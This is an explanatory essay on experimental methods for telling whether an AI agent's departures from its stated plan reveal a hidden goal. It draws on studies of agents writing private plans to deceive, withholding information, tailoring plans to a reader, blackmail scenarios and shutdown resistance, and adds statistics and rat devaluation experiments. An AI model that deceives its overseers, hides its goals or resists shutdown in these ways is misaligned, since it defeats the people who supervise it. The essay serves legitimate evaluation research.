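In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) selected 160 tasks in simulated customer service and everyday applications such as travel booking. In each task, the agent could start by looking up either of two useful pieces of information, A or B. The researchers wrote pairs of plans that differed only in whether A or B came first. They also ran every task without a plan. On the retail tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna chose A in 90.9 percent of runs with the A plan, 84.9 percent with no plan and 0.3 percent with the B plan.

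The agent usually chose A even without a plan, so the A plan could raise that rate only slightly, and it did so by 6.0 points. With the B plan, the rate was 84.6 points lower than with no plan and 90.6 points lower than with the A plan. Someone who compared only the A-plan and no-plan runs might conclude that the agent pays little attention to plans, a mistake that Li and colleagues call the default trap.

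The purchasing agent presents the same problem. If it orders from A in 85 percent of runs without making a plan, then an order from A after the plan "buy from A" is weak evidence that the plan guided the order. Suppose instead that the agent usually orders from B when it has made no plan and receives an irrelevant message. The plan "buy from A" would then differ from its default choice. The agent may have written the plan to please a reader, or being asked for a plan may have led it to work through the prices for the first time.

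A default can depend on the order of a list. In a further test on 40 retail and airline tasks, Li and colleagues reversed the order of a customer's records. Without a plan, the share of runs in which the agent chose A fell by between 63 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task. For Luna on the retail tasks, it fell from 96.7 percent to zero. When the agent had a plan, it followed the plan almost every time in either order. They didn't test plans that agents write themselves, but a model that picks the first record on a list may also plan to buy from the first supplier on one. If the experimenter always lists A first, a plan to "buy from A" may reflect only A's position.

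Li and colleagues found almost perfect control and Oota and colleagues found poor adherence, but the two studies measured very different things. Li and colleagues looked at one early choice, with the plan in an instruction that stayed in view. In the runs that Oota and colleagues scored, the agent had to complete every checkable step of its own plan in order. In another of Li and colleagues' experiments, a single sentence about priority shifted the choice by between 87 and 100 points on the retail and airline tasks. A short plan for one choice that the agent is about to make therefore has a good chance of controlling that choice. If the agent departs from such a plan, losing its place is a less likely explanation.

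### Private and public plans

An agent may write one plan for its own use and another for its manager. *When Agents Lie* (2026) asked agents in repeated games for a private plan and a public announcement before they acted. In the conditions with the most deception, over 90 percent of departures from the announcement were already in the private plan. An experimenter who recorded only the announcement could have mistaken these departures for changes of mind.

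The procedure itself may encourage such results, since it gives the agent a separate place to plan a lie. In a 2026 workshop paper, *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested whether premeditation comes from the agents or from the way researchers evaluate them. They placed GPT-5.4 agents in a simulation where the agents gathered resources and could communicate freely. The prompts presented the agents' goals as a story and did not mention deception or strategy.

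Across 6,000 observations, each covering one agent in one round, about 19 percent were premeditated when the agents' goals were aligned (1 premeditated for every 4.23 impulsive) and about 80 percent when their goals competed (4.01 to 1). So this model doesn't show the overwhelming premeditation of earlier studies in every setting. But the simulation differed from the earlier games in several ways at once, so the results don't isolate the effect of asking for a private plan.

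In 61 to 93 percent of the premeditated rounds, the agents withheld information and sent no deceptive messages. A procedure that requires an announcement in every round would miss this, because the agents couldn't stay silent. The purchasing agent could likewise favour B by never mentioning a discount that A had offered. If the experimenter asks only "A or B?", the agent can't record such a plan. The experimenter should therefore ask what the agent will report as well as what it will order, and should allow it to do neither.

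A plan labeled private may still be insincere, because the experimenter reads it and the agent may well suspect that. But if the agent writes "A" whenever the manager has to approve the plan and "B" when its instructions call the plan working notes, the difference is direct evidence that the agent adapts the plan to its reader.

### What asking for a plan does to the agent

Once the agent has answered, the experimenter can leave the question and the answer in the transcript or remove them. If they stay, the agent can consult its plan, but the text may also influence the action simply because the model continues from it. If the experimenter removes them, the action may differ from the plan only because the agent no longer had the plan.

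Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, measured how much a request for a plan and the model's reply affect its internal state. They gave Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, 80 simulated household tasks. Before the model's second action, a message told it to state a step-by-step plan and list each physical action in order. The researchers then replayed the same run with the request and the plan removed, and compared the model's internal activity just before each action in the two versions. Their measure is zero when the two patterns of activity point in the same direction and grows as they diverge.

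Before the plan, the difference was practically zero, as it should be for identical text. It was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and fell to 0.110 at the second. A smaller Llama model showed a similar drop. In a less controlled set of runs with another model, Qwen3-32B, the difference grew over time instead.

This result doesn't show that the Llama models forgot their plans after one step. As Mehta and Datta point out, the version with the plan was also longer, which shifted the position of everything after the plan. The agent's later reasoning appeared in both versions and sometimes repeated parts of the plan, so deleting the original exchange may leave traces of the plan elsewhere in the transcript. A difference in internal activity also need not change the action. Still, the result is a reason to let the agent order soon after it plans, while the exchange makes a large difference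 to the model's processing.

In a separate test by Mehta and Datta, with 150 runs per group, agents that kept their full history succeeded in 56.7 percent of runs. The rate fell to 22.0 percent when a program deleted all but the opening instructions and the four most recent messages. Keeping the plan as well did not help, with a success rate of 20.7 percent. The researchers lack the records needed to calculate margins of error, but the drop from full history is large. An agent needs its earlier observations to carry out its plan, so runs meant to show the effect of having no plan should remove only the plan.

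Writing a plan may also change how well the agent does the task. When Oota and colleagues had agents plan first, DeepSeek-V4's success on household tasks rose from 44 to 48 percent. On Mind2Web, success fell slightly for all three models, with DeepSeek-V4's falling from 5.8 to 3.8 percent. Assigned plans also had mixed effects in Li and colleagues' experiments, where changes in success ranged from a fall of 19.4 points to a rise of 8.3. None of the changes on the retail and airline tasks was clearly distinguishable from zero. Asking for a plan is therefore an intervention that could improve or worsen the purchasing agent's orders, and the experimenter has to measure its effect by including runs in which the agent isn't asked for a plan.

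Some systems enforce the plan by having the surrounding program carry out its steps. Companies have good reason to want this, since in Oota and colleagues' household tasks, the best system that built the plan's structure into the program raised DeepSeek-V4's success from 48 to 92 percent, partly by trying several plans and choosing the best result. But such a program would be useless for studying why an agent departs from its plan, because it would prevent the agent from doing so.

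### A recording procedure

For the purchasing agent, these findings suggest the following procedure.

1. Save the transcript, files and state of the tools before asking for a plan, and make many copies.
2. In some copies, ask only what the agent will do. In others, ask what it will order and report if B quotes below 100, if B quotes 100 or more, if no quote arrives, or if something else happens. Allow answers such as "order nothing" and "ask the manager". Keeping the two questions in separate copies prevents the list of quotes from influencing the open answer.
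3. Have the agent write these plans itself, without recommending one. Ask each question in several copies, since the answers may vary even when nothing has changed. This variation is the baseline inconsistency that the later analysis needs.
4. Ask how likely B is to be cheap, how likely the agent is to order from B, and why, but only in copies that will not go on to an order. The answers then can't influence the action.
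5. Send the same message from B, or the same irrelevant message, to copies with a plan and to copies in which the agent never made one. Leave the plan in view where there is one, and let the agent order immediately afterwards. The copies without a plan show its default.
6. In further copies, assign the plan "buy from A" or "buy from B", with all other text identical. If the orders do not follow the assigned plan after an irrelevant message, then plans have little control over this agent, and a departure from its own plan says little about its goal.
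7. List A first in half the copies of every kind and B first in the other half.
8. If the agent may be writing plans to please its manager, repeat the procedure with instructions that describe the plan as working notes, and again with instructions that the manager must approve it.
9. Before looking at any orders, write down which order counts as a deviation under each plan and message, and have a program apply that rule.

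## Which observations are varied, and what does each response show?

Suppose the plan record is "buy from A". The experimenter sends different messages to copies of the agent and counts how many order from B after each one. A message is useful if it rules out a possible explanation for an order from B.

### Branching from the saved plan

Each branched run starts from the saved state, with one message added, and continues until the agent places an order. If h is everything in the saved state, including the plan, and m is the message, the quantity to estimate is

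P(order from B | h, m),

the probability that the agent orders from B given that history and that message.

Branching every run from one saved history is more informative than starting each run from scratch, because the plan stays the same. Otherwise the agent would write a slightly different plan each time, and the runs with a low quote might happen to have the more tentative plans. But the result applies only to that history, so the experimenter should repeat the comparison from several.

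The experimenter can change what the agent observes without changing anything else in its environment. *CG-World* (2026), a dataset and protocol for models that predict how an environment changes, calls this an observational intervention. Withholding a quote changes only the observation, because B's price is the same whether or not the agent sees it. Changing the quote from 90 to 120 also requires changing the price if the quote is to be true. But the agent can only respond to the quote, so the experimenter should compare the orders rather than the amounts paid.

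The branches soon stop being comparable. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes rerunning web-browsing agents after removing the action each had chosen at the first step. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs only 28 percent of the time, and the pages it had reached shared about half their words. Removing an option is a bigger disturbance than adding a message, but the purchasing agent's branches could also diverge, so that the agent is negotiating with B in one and filling in A's order form in another. The experimenter should therefore compare the first action after the message, counting a request for another quote as a separate response.

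The message also has to arrive before the agent starts thinking about its order. When Okcu and colleagues forced gpt-oss-20b to choose an action at many points in its reasoning, its preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through. In decisions where the model also announced a choice in its reasoning, the preference had nearly always settled before the announcement, typically 523 tokens earlier (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes). A quote that arrives late in the reasoning may therefore come after the agent has decided.

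Models tend to ignore or overwrite a thought that doesn't fit, so a doubt about supplier A written directly into the agent's reasoning may have little effect. A supplier's email avoids this problem because it is supposed to come from outside. Macar and colleagues edited models' reasoning in scenarios where models blackmail someone or expose wrongdoing. Handwritten sentences had little effect on the final decision, while sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated itself, in the same context, had much larger effects. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5 percent of the handwritten sentences made no difference even to the text around them, compared with 11.4 percent of the model's own.

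### What each message rules out

In the purchasing example, the experimenter could use the following conditions:

- Nothing new: the experimenter tells the agent to continue.
- An irrelevant notice: the office will close an hour early on Friday.
- Information confirming the plan: B's provisional quote is "high", and such quotes are right 90 percent of the time.
- Weak information against the plan: the quote is "low", but such quotes are right only 60 or 80 percent of the time.
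- Strong information against the plan: the quote is "low" and right 90 percent of the time, or B quotes exactly 90.
- Information withheld silently: B sends a quote, and the experimenter removes it before the agent can see it.
- Information withheld openly: the agent learns that B has sent a quote but can't read it.

If the agent orders from B after receiving no new information, news about prices cannot be the reason. The agent may have forgotten its plan, chosen B by chance, stated a plan it didn't intend to follow, or preferred B. This condition shows how often the agent departs from its plan unprompted, which the experimenter needs to know to interpret the other conditions.

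The irrelevant notice controls for interruption. Any message adds text between the plan and the order and may suggest that something has changed. A notice with the same length and layout as a quote does this too, but is unrelated to price. If orders from B become more common after a low quote but not after the notice, interruption doesn't explain the increase. The notice must also be irrelevant to any goal the experimenter suspects the agent has. News about layoffs at B would be a poor choice if the agent might care about B's staff.

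A quote also differs from the notice in that it mentions B, and the agent might order from B simply because it has just read the name. A "high" quote mentions B just as prominently but makes A the better choice. If the agent switches after "low" and not after "high", it is responding to the quoted price.

The messages should otherwise be as similar as possible. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) used closely matched texts to study changes of confidence in mathematical reasoning. It cut a model's solution just after the model had committed to a step, then attached continuations in which the model's confidence rose, held steady or fell. The continuations matched the style of the original, were one to four sentences long, and differed only in the intended change of belief. That change had to be in the content, not in a marker such as "wait" or "hmm". For the purchasing agent, B's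 low quote should not include the word "urgent" unless its high quote does too.

Comparing weak and strong quotes shows whether the agent takes their reliability into account. If "low" is right 60 percent of the time, B's expected price is still about 108, so an agent that minimises cost should stay with A. If it is right 90 percent of the time, the agent should switch. An agent that switches equally often in both cases may be reacting to the word "low", or it may tend to buy from B whatever the quote. The 60 percent quote is a better test than the 80 percent quote, which is too close to the threshold.

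None of these comparisons works if the task is unclear. *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, an Alignment Forum post based on work with more than 20 test environments, recommends putting effort into ruling out ambiguity, conflicting instructions and confusion. The purchasing agent's instructions should therefore define the price, including any delivery charge, and specify how far to trust a provisional quote and whether the agent may order while still waiting for a quote.

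### When a message is missing

Silent withholding shows what a piece of information contributed. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) used this method on a search agent based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The agent answered 1,000 questions by searching Wikipedia. The researchers deleted each document the agent had read from the search results, one at a time, kept everything before that point the same and reran the rest. They also gave each document and the question to a model with no search history, to see whether the document improved its answer.

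About 36 percent of the documents helped the agent but not the model without a history. The researchers measured help to the agent by combining the quality of its answer, the quality of its next search and the number of steps it took. For a question about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor, one passage named the governor but not her party. The passage couldn't answer the question, but the agent needed the name for its next search. Some of the measured effects may instead come from random variation or from the shorter text left after deleting a document. The researchers reduced random variation by having the model always choose its most probable output, but this doesn't remove it entirely.

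Their result is a reason to be careful with irrelevant notices, because we can't always tell from reading a message whether it will affect what an agent does. A notice that the office is closing early could make the purchasing agent hurry and choose the supplier with the shorter order form. Using several unrelated notices reduces this risk.

Even the absence of a message can be informative. Suppose B warns its customers on 90 percent of the days when its price is high, never warns them when it is low, and would send any warning between the agent's plan and its order. Out of 100 days, no warning arrives on 37, made up of the 30 days when B's price is low and 7 of the 70 when it is high. If the agent knows how B behaves and receives no warning, it should raise its probability that B's price is low from 0.30 to 30/37, or about 0.81. B's expected price is then about 96, so the agent should order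 from B. An experimenter who assumed that the agent learns nothing when no message is sent would wrongly record that order as a residual deviation.

Silence can also count against B. If B usually replies quickly when it has a good price to offer, an unanswered request for a quote suggests that it is expensive. For the nothing-new condition to work, the agent must be just as likely to hear nothing when B is cheap as when it is expensive:

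P(no message | B cheap) = P(no message | B expensive).

The experimenter can check this by asking separate copies of the agent, before and after the silence, how likely B is to be cheap. If the answer changes from 0.3, the silence has affected the agent's belief.

When information is withheld openly, the reason matters. A fault that blocks all of today's email gives no information about B's price, so the agent's probability should stay at 0.3. If the manager read the quote and then hid it, the agent may reasonably wonder whether the manager is trying to stop it from buying from B, perhaps because the price is high. Comparing the silent and open versions shows whether knowing that something is missing affects the agent. An agent looking for an excuse to order from B might use the missing information as one.

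Open withholding also gives the agent a reason to wait or ask. An exact quote is worth 3 to an agent that minimises cost, so it should wait for one if the delay costs less than that. An agent willing to pay 120 to buy from B has no use for the quote, since it will order from B either way. If an agent orders from B immediately when it could have waited at no cost, that is weak evidence that the price didn't matter to it, since carelessness could also explain why it didn't ask.

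### An agent that wants to help B

To make the suspected preference for B specific, suppose that B has a sales target and the agent values helping B meet it at 15. The agent still cares about the company's money, so it treats an order from B as if it cost 15 less than the actual price. The agent knows about the target from the beginning and believes that B has not yet met it.

Before any quote arrives, B's expected price is 111, but this agent counts it as 96, so it prefers B to A, which costs 100. It will keep preferring B as long as its probability that B is cheap is above 1/6, whereas the cost-minimiser switches to B only above 2/3.

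| What the agent receives | Probability that B is cheap | Cost-minimiser counts B as | It orders from | Agent that wants to help B counts B as | It orders from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.30 | 111 | A | 96 | B |
| "Low", right 80% of the time | 0.63 | 101.1 | A | 86.1 | B |
| "Low", right 90% of the time | 0.79 | 96.2 | B | 81.2 | B |
| Exact quote of 90 | 1 | 90 | B | 75 | B |
| Exact quote of 120 | 0 | 120 | A | 105 | A |
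| News that B has already met its target | 0.30 | 111 | A | 111 | A |

The two goals lead to different orders only when the agent's probability that B is cheap is between 1/6 and 2/3 and B still needs the sale. The order can therefore distinguish the two agents when they receive no new information or the 80 percent quote. After the 90 percent quote or either exact quote, both agents place the same order, so repeated runs would not distinguish them.

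A quote of 120 exposes an agent that favours B only if the agent values the sale to B at more than 20. To detect a weaker preference, the experimenter can change the range of possible prices in the company's instructions before the agent plans. At an exact quote of 110, the cost-minimiser buys from A, while the agent that wants to help B counts B's price as 95 and buys from B. The experimenter can quote 105, 110, 115 and 120 in different branches to find where the agent stops buying from B and estimate how much extra it will pay.

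Contingent plans have the same limitation. Either agent could sincerely answer "B at 90 and A at 120" when asked what it will do after each exact quote, and then do that. Asking what the agent will do if no quote arrives is more informative, because the cost-minimiser should answer A and the agent that wants to help B should answer B.

The news about B's target distinguishes the two agents even though both order from A afterwards. Without the news, the cost-minimiser would still order from A, but the agent that wants to help B would order from B, so only the second agent's choice differs between the two conditions. The target must be unrelated to B's price, since an agent might otherwise infer that B stops offering discounts once it has met the target. An agent that prefers B for some other reason, such as B's position on the list, would order from B in both conditions.

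*Why did my model do that* reports a similar comparison with a real model, Kimi K2.5, which had to improve a funding pitch for a company involved in surveillance. The recipient's stake in the company and its finances appeared to affect whether the model raised the alarm. One would expect a model driven purely by ethics to do so more uniformly.

An agent that sincerely wanted to help B, though, would have planned to buy from B from the start. Without new information, it would have followed that plan, just as a cost-minimiser would have followed its plan to buy from A. So if the agent plans to buy from A and then orders from B unprompted, neither goal alone explains the change. The agent may have concealed its preference when it wrote the plan, acquired the preference later, forgotten the plan or chosen at random. The change is evidence of an alternative goal only if there is a plausible reason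 that the goal didn't show in the plan.

### Guaranteeing the outcome another way

The news about the sales target is an example of a more general test of intention. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, consider what an agent would do if the outcome were going to happen anyway. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow without her, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends their growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it, even though he knows he will.

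Suppose an agent takes one action when it could have taken another. Now suppose the second action were also certain to produce a particular outcome of the first. If the agent would then find the second action just as good, it intends that outcome. This definition depends on the agent's beliefs and utilities, which the experimenter can't observe, so Ward and colleagues give a second definition that uses only behaviour.

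They represent the environment by a causal model M, which specifies how each variable depends on others, and the agent's behaviour by a policy π, which gives its decision for whatever information it has. A policy oracle Γ is a function that takes each possible change to M and returns the policy that the agent would adopt. Γ(M) is therefore the agent's policy in the unchanged environment. According to their Definition 13, leaving out some details, an agent with policy π = Γ(M) behaviourally intends to cause the outcomes O if

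Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with O fixed as π would have produced it).

In the purchasing example, M is the situation without any news. The agent that wants to help B has a policy of ordering from B, and the outcome is that B meets its target. The news that B has already met the target fixes that outcome. Since the agent then switches to A, the definition implies that it intended to help B meet the target.

The full definition allows an agent to have several reasons for one action. Suppose the agent also values protecting jobs at B at 15. It counts B's expected price as 81 with no new information and as 96 after learning that B has met its target, so it orders from B in both cases. Testing the target alone would suggest that it didn't matter. If the jobs are also safe whatever the agent does, B counts as 111 and the agent switches to A. The definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that changes the agent's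 policy when guaranteed, which excludes irrelevant side effects. It also lets the experimenter fix an outcome only in particular circumstances, because the agent's action may cause it on some occasions and chance on others. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that checking every possible set is infeasible in practice.

The behavioural definition provably agrees with the definition based on beliefs and utilities under two assumptions. The first is that the agent is robustly optimal, meaning that it maximises expected utility after every change to the environment. This is a strong version of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable. The second is that the agent keeps its original policy only if that policy is strictly better than the alternative. Suppose the company guarantees that it will pay exactly 100 whichever supplier the agent chooses. An agent that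 only minimises cost is then indifferent between A and B. If it still orders from A, the behavioural test implies that it didn't intend to keep the cost at 100, although cost was its only concern.

The experimenter and the agent must also understand the situation the same way. If the agent doesn't believe the news about B's target, it won't see the news as guaranteeing the outcome.

Ward and colleagues applied the test to agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding obstacles. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put the coin in front of it, it ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level, so getting the coin did not fully explain why it moved right. Another agent, trained with coins in varied places, no longer headed for the end when the coin was in front of it, so the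 test implies that it intended to get the coin.

The test was also tried on GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models. When a user suspected a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 recommended calling for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. In another example, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting when the user said "banana" but continued when the user said "apple" instead. The "apple" reply works like an irrelevant notice, showing that the model doesn't stop hinting after just any fruit.

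Another example shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that the model had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence, which named the explosive, may have alerted the model to what it was translating, in which case it had not intended to teach the user. The sentence may instead have led the model to give more weight to avoiding harm, in which case it may have intended to teach the user at first.

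News about B's sales target could have a similar side effect, because it might make an agent worry about a conflict of interest and order from A to be safe. To check this, the experimenter can tell other copies of the agent that B has not yet met its target. An agent that wants to help B should then still order from B, while an agent worried about a conflict of interest should order from A after either message.

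The result of a single exchange with GPT-4 could also be due to chance. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) restated the test for language models. The experimenter changes the prompt so that the outcome will happen whatever the model answers, samples a new answer, and checks whether its meaning has changed. Because answers can also change at random, they looked for consistent adaptation across many examples. In one multiple-choice question, the user had a headache, and the options included a painkiller, rest in a quiet room and alcohol. A second version added that the user had already taken a painkiller. A model showed an intention to help if it chose a helpful option in the first version and a different helpful option in the second. GPT-4 and the other strongest models tested scored nearly perfectly, while the smallest models scored lowest, which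 suggests that a failure to adapt can result from weak reasoning.

A low score doesn't necessarily mean better behaviour. Other questions tested whether models chose unethical means to a goal, such as spreading rumours about a superior because the superior's job was the only suitable one. A second version of the prompt removed that reason. A 13-billion-parameter Llama model had the lowest score for unethical intention, but it typically chose the unethical option in both versions. Similarly, a purchasing agent that always orders from B will show no sign of caring about B's sales target, but is still a bad buyer for the company.

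### Outcome devaluation in rats

Psychologists have long used a similar approach to test whether an animal acts to obtain a particular reward. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food regardless of what they did. They then made one group averse to the food it had earned and a control group averse to the free food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) explain in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* that the experimenters did this by pairing eating with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill.

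Finally, Adams and Dickinson let the rats press the lever without receiving any food. Rats that had become averse to the earned food pressed less than the control group. The result was the same whether the researchers had originally presented the two foods on separate days or alternated them within each session. This suggests that the rats had learned which food pressing produced, and pressed less because they no longer wanted it.

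The control rats had also become averse to a food, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a general effect of illness or aversion doesn't explain the difference. A matching control for the purchasing agent would be news that A, rather than B, has met its sales target. The message is almost the same, but an agent that wants to help B would have no reason to change its order.

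Withholding the food during the test also matters because, without feedback, the rats have to rely on what they have already learned, as *Long-term effects of THC exposure on reward learning and motivated behavior* explains of a similar test. If pressing had produced the food, they could have learned during the test that it now led to something unpleasant. For the same reason, the experimenter should examine the purchasing agent's first order, before it receives a supplier's response.

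But devaluation changes how much the animal wants the outcome, whereas the news about B's target changes only whether an order will help B. A closer parallel is contingency degradation, described in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*. After an animal has learned to press a lever for food, the experimenter provides the food whether or not it presses, and the animal then presses less often.

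An animal that does not adapt does not necessarily have another goal. According to *The three principles of action*, continuing to press after either kind of change is a sign of habit, in which a stimulus triggers the action without the animal evaluating its consequences. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets ate fewer of them but pressed the levers about as much as untreated rats when no pellets arrived. They pressed less than untreated rats only when pressing produced pellets. An agent that keeps ordering from B after learning about the target may likewise be following a fixed pattern, such as choosing the first supplier on the list.

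Rats may also need direct experience before they act on a reward's new value. In earlier experiments that Balleine and colleagues describe, a single pairing of sucrose with illness reduced lever pressing only if the rats had tasted the sucrose again. Rescorla found a reduction without the second taste, and the 2005 experiments suggest that the results may differ because of how close the action is to the reward. Thirsty rats had to pull a chain and press a lever in sequence to obtain sucrose. After one pairing of sucrose with illness, they performed the action closer to the reward less often, but they reduced the earlier action only if they had tasted the sucrose again.

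A language model can change its answer after a single new sentence, as GPT-4 did when told that the ambulance was coming. The experimenter can also restore the same saved state and try another message, whereas Adams and Dickinson had to compare different rats. Rats leave no record of their plans, so the experiment could show what they were pressing the lever for, but not whether they had planned to do something else.

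## How are real revisions separated from noise, forgetting and error?

An AI agent can state its plan, so an experimenter can count how often it departs from that plan. The count includes sensible revisions as well as departures caused by chance, forgetting and mistakes. To separate them, the experimenter compares how often the agent departs from its plan under different conditions, works out how precise that comparison is, and tests the agent directly for forgetting and mistakes.

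### What to count

A condition's deviation rate is the share of its runs in which the agent deviates from the plan record. When the agent has learned nothing relevant, this rate measures residual deviation, and only the part above baseline inconsistency needs explaining. The effect of relevant information is the deviation rate after a relevant message minus the rate when the agent receives nothing new.

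The numbers below are invented. Two agents, X and Y, have each recorded the plan "buy from A". For each agent, the experimenter branches 200 runs per condition from one saved history and counts the orders from B. The first row shows baseline inconsistency, which is the number of runs that named B when asked for the plan again.

| Condition | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for the plan again | 6 (3%) | 10 (5%) |
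| Nothing new | 8 (4%) | 80 (40%) |
| Irrelevant notice | 10 (5%) | 76 (38%) |
| Exact quote of 120 | 6 (3%) | 12 (6%) |
| Exact quote of 90 | 188 (94%) | 192 (96%) |

With nothing new, X deviates in 4 percent of runs and Y in 40 percent, a difference of 36 percentage points. The precision of that figure depends on its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary if the experimenter repeated the runs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a rate p from n runs as √(p(1 − p)/n). For a difference between two separate groups, the squared standard errors add:

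√(0.04 × 0.96/200 + 0.40 × 0.60/200) = 0.037.

The 95% interval runs from 29 to 43 points, which is 1.96 standard errors (about 7 points) either side of the estimate. Sampling chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference between the agents. Y's residual deviation is also 35 points above its own baseline inconsistency, so unstable answers alone don't explain it.

The interval does not explain why Y deviates. Y may want to help B, or it may overestimate the chance that B is cheap. It may have lost track of the plan, or it may judge prices against a reference point that has shifted since it planned.

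The other rows show that X and Y respond almost equally to a known price. Changing the quote from 120 to 90 raises the deviation rate by 91 points for X and 90 for Y. The agents differ in how they choose without a price, so adding a quote of 90 raises X's rate by 90 points but Y's by only 56.

Percentage points can also mislead when the starting rates differ. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a pre-registered study from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends comparing odds, meaning the probability of an action divided by the probability of its absence. A rise from 1 to 5 percent and a rise from 50 to 54 percent are both 4 points, but the first multiplies the odds by about 5 and the second by about 1.2. Y's odds of deviating without new information are 16 times X's. A company still needs the percentages to estimate what the deviations will cost.

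Järviniemi and colleagues also argue that changes in a rate distinguish hypotheses better than the rate itself. Suppose a model resists shutdown in a scenario that researchers designed to produce resistance. The model may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or a carefully crafted scenario may be able to make it do almost anything. Removing the threat of shutdown and measuring the change helps to distinguish these explanations. Similarly, Y's 40 percent could come from the wording of the task, but the wording alone would not explain a fall when Y learns that B has met its sales target.

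### Comparing two goals when the agent makes mistakes

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the observation under one explanation divided by its probability under the other.

Suppose an agent orders from the better supplier for its goal 95 percent of the time and from the other supplier by mistake 5 percent of the time. Without new information, the better choice is A under the stated goal of lowest cost and B under the alternative goal of helping B, valued at 15 per sale. An order from B is therefore 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as probable under the alternative goal as under the stated goal, and an order from A is 19 times as probable under the stated goal. After an exact quote of 90, B is the better choice under both goals, so the ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1 and the order is no evidence of which goal the agent has.

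If mistakes are independent between runs, the ratios multiply. Three orders from B and none from A give a combined ratio of 19³ = 6,859. An experimenter who initially thought only one agent in a thousand had the alternative goal would now put the probability that this agent has it at about 87 percent.

Agent Y shows that the ratio can strongly favour a description that doesn't fit the data. Y ordered from B in 80 runs and from A in 120, which gives a ratio of 19⁸⁰⁻¹²⁰, or about 10⁵¹ to one in favour of the stated goal. Yet an agent that minimises cost with a 5 percent error rate would order from B in about 10 of 200 runs, and would almost never do so in 80. The other description fits even worse, so the experimenter also has to check whether the favoured description could have produced the data.

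At least two other descriptions would fit. Y may pursue B's interests in about 39 percent of runs and the lowest cost in the rest, or it may always pursue the lowest cost but miscalculate B's expected price in about 40 percent of runs. Both also predict few orders from B at 120, since an agent that wants to help B values giving it a sale at only 15. An exact quote of 110 distinguishes them because it leaves nothing to calculate. A cost-minimiser that only miscalculates expected prices would order from A, while an agent that sometimes helps B would still sometimes order from B.

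### How many independent observations are there?

If an ambiguous sentence early in the transcript makes the agent favour B, the sentence may have the same effect in every branch from that history. An experimenter who uses several histories therefore has to account for the similarity between runs that share a history.

Suppose the 200 runs in which Y receives no new information come from ten histories, with 20 branches each. In four histories Y orders from B every time, and in the other six it never does. The rate is still 40 percent, but the experimenter has ten independent observations, not 200. The standard error rises from 3.5 points to 15.5, and the 95% interval widens from about ±7 points to about ±30. Even that is too narrow, because the usual formula assumes many more than ten groups.

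Statisticians call this clustering. Miller's formula for a clustered standard error adds a term for how far scores within each group vary together. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small. The paper resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases, because paraphrases of one question are not independent. For the purchasing agent, the experimenter would resample whole histories.

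More branches per history help only up to a point. If the experimenter uses H histories with K branches each, the variance of the average rate is

(variance between histories + average variance within a history/K)/H.

Increasing K shrinks only the second term. In an example from Miller, where the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, going from one run to two cuts the variance by a third, and going from one to four cuts it by half. Adding more runs can never cut it by more than two thirds. Once extra runs help little, the experimenter would do better to save more histories.

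Using every history in every condition also reduces noise. If a tentative plan makes orders from B more common whatever the message, comparing conditions within each history cancels much of that variation. Miller recommends such paired comparisons whenever possible.

Miller advises against changing the model's sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less probable words, unless the aim is to study the model at the new setting. Lowering the temperature to zero would remove the randomness, because the model would always pick the most probable word. But if Y's choice came down to a single word and B had a 40 percent probability, Y would then order from A every time, and its residual deviation would disappear from the data.

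### Showing that a difference is negligible

Agent X deviates from its plan in 4% of runs when it receives no new information, against a baseline inconsistency of 3%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +5 points, so the experimenter has found no clear excess but hasn't shown that there is none. An experiment with only ten runs per condition could miss even a large excess. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which tests whether compressed models still match the originals, committed in its registration not to "interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence".

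To show that a difference is negligible, the experimenter first declares a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. The experimenter then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference above the margin and one to rule out a difference below minus the margin. At the usual 5% level, both tests succeed if the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. For X, that interval runs from about −2 to +4 points, which fits inside a margin of 5 points but not 3. With 50 runs per condition and the same rates, it would run from −5 to +7, and the result would be inconclusive even with the 5-point margin.

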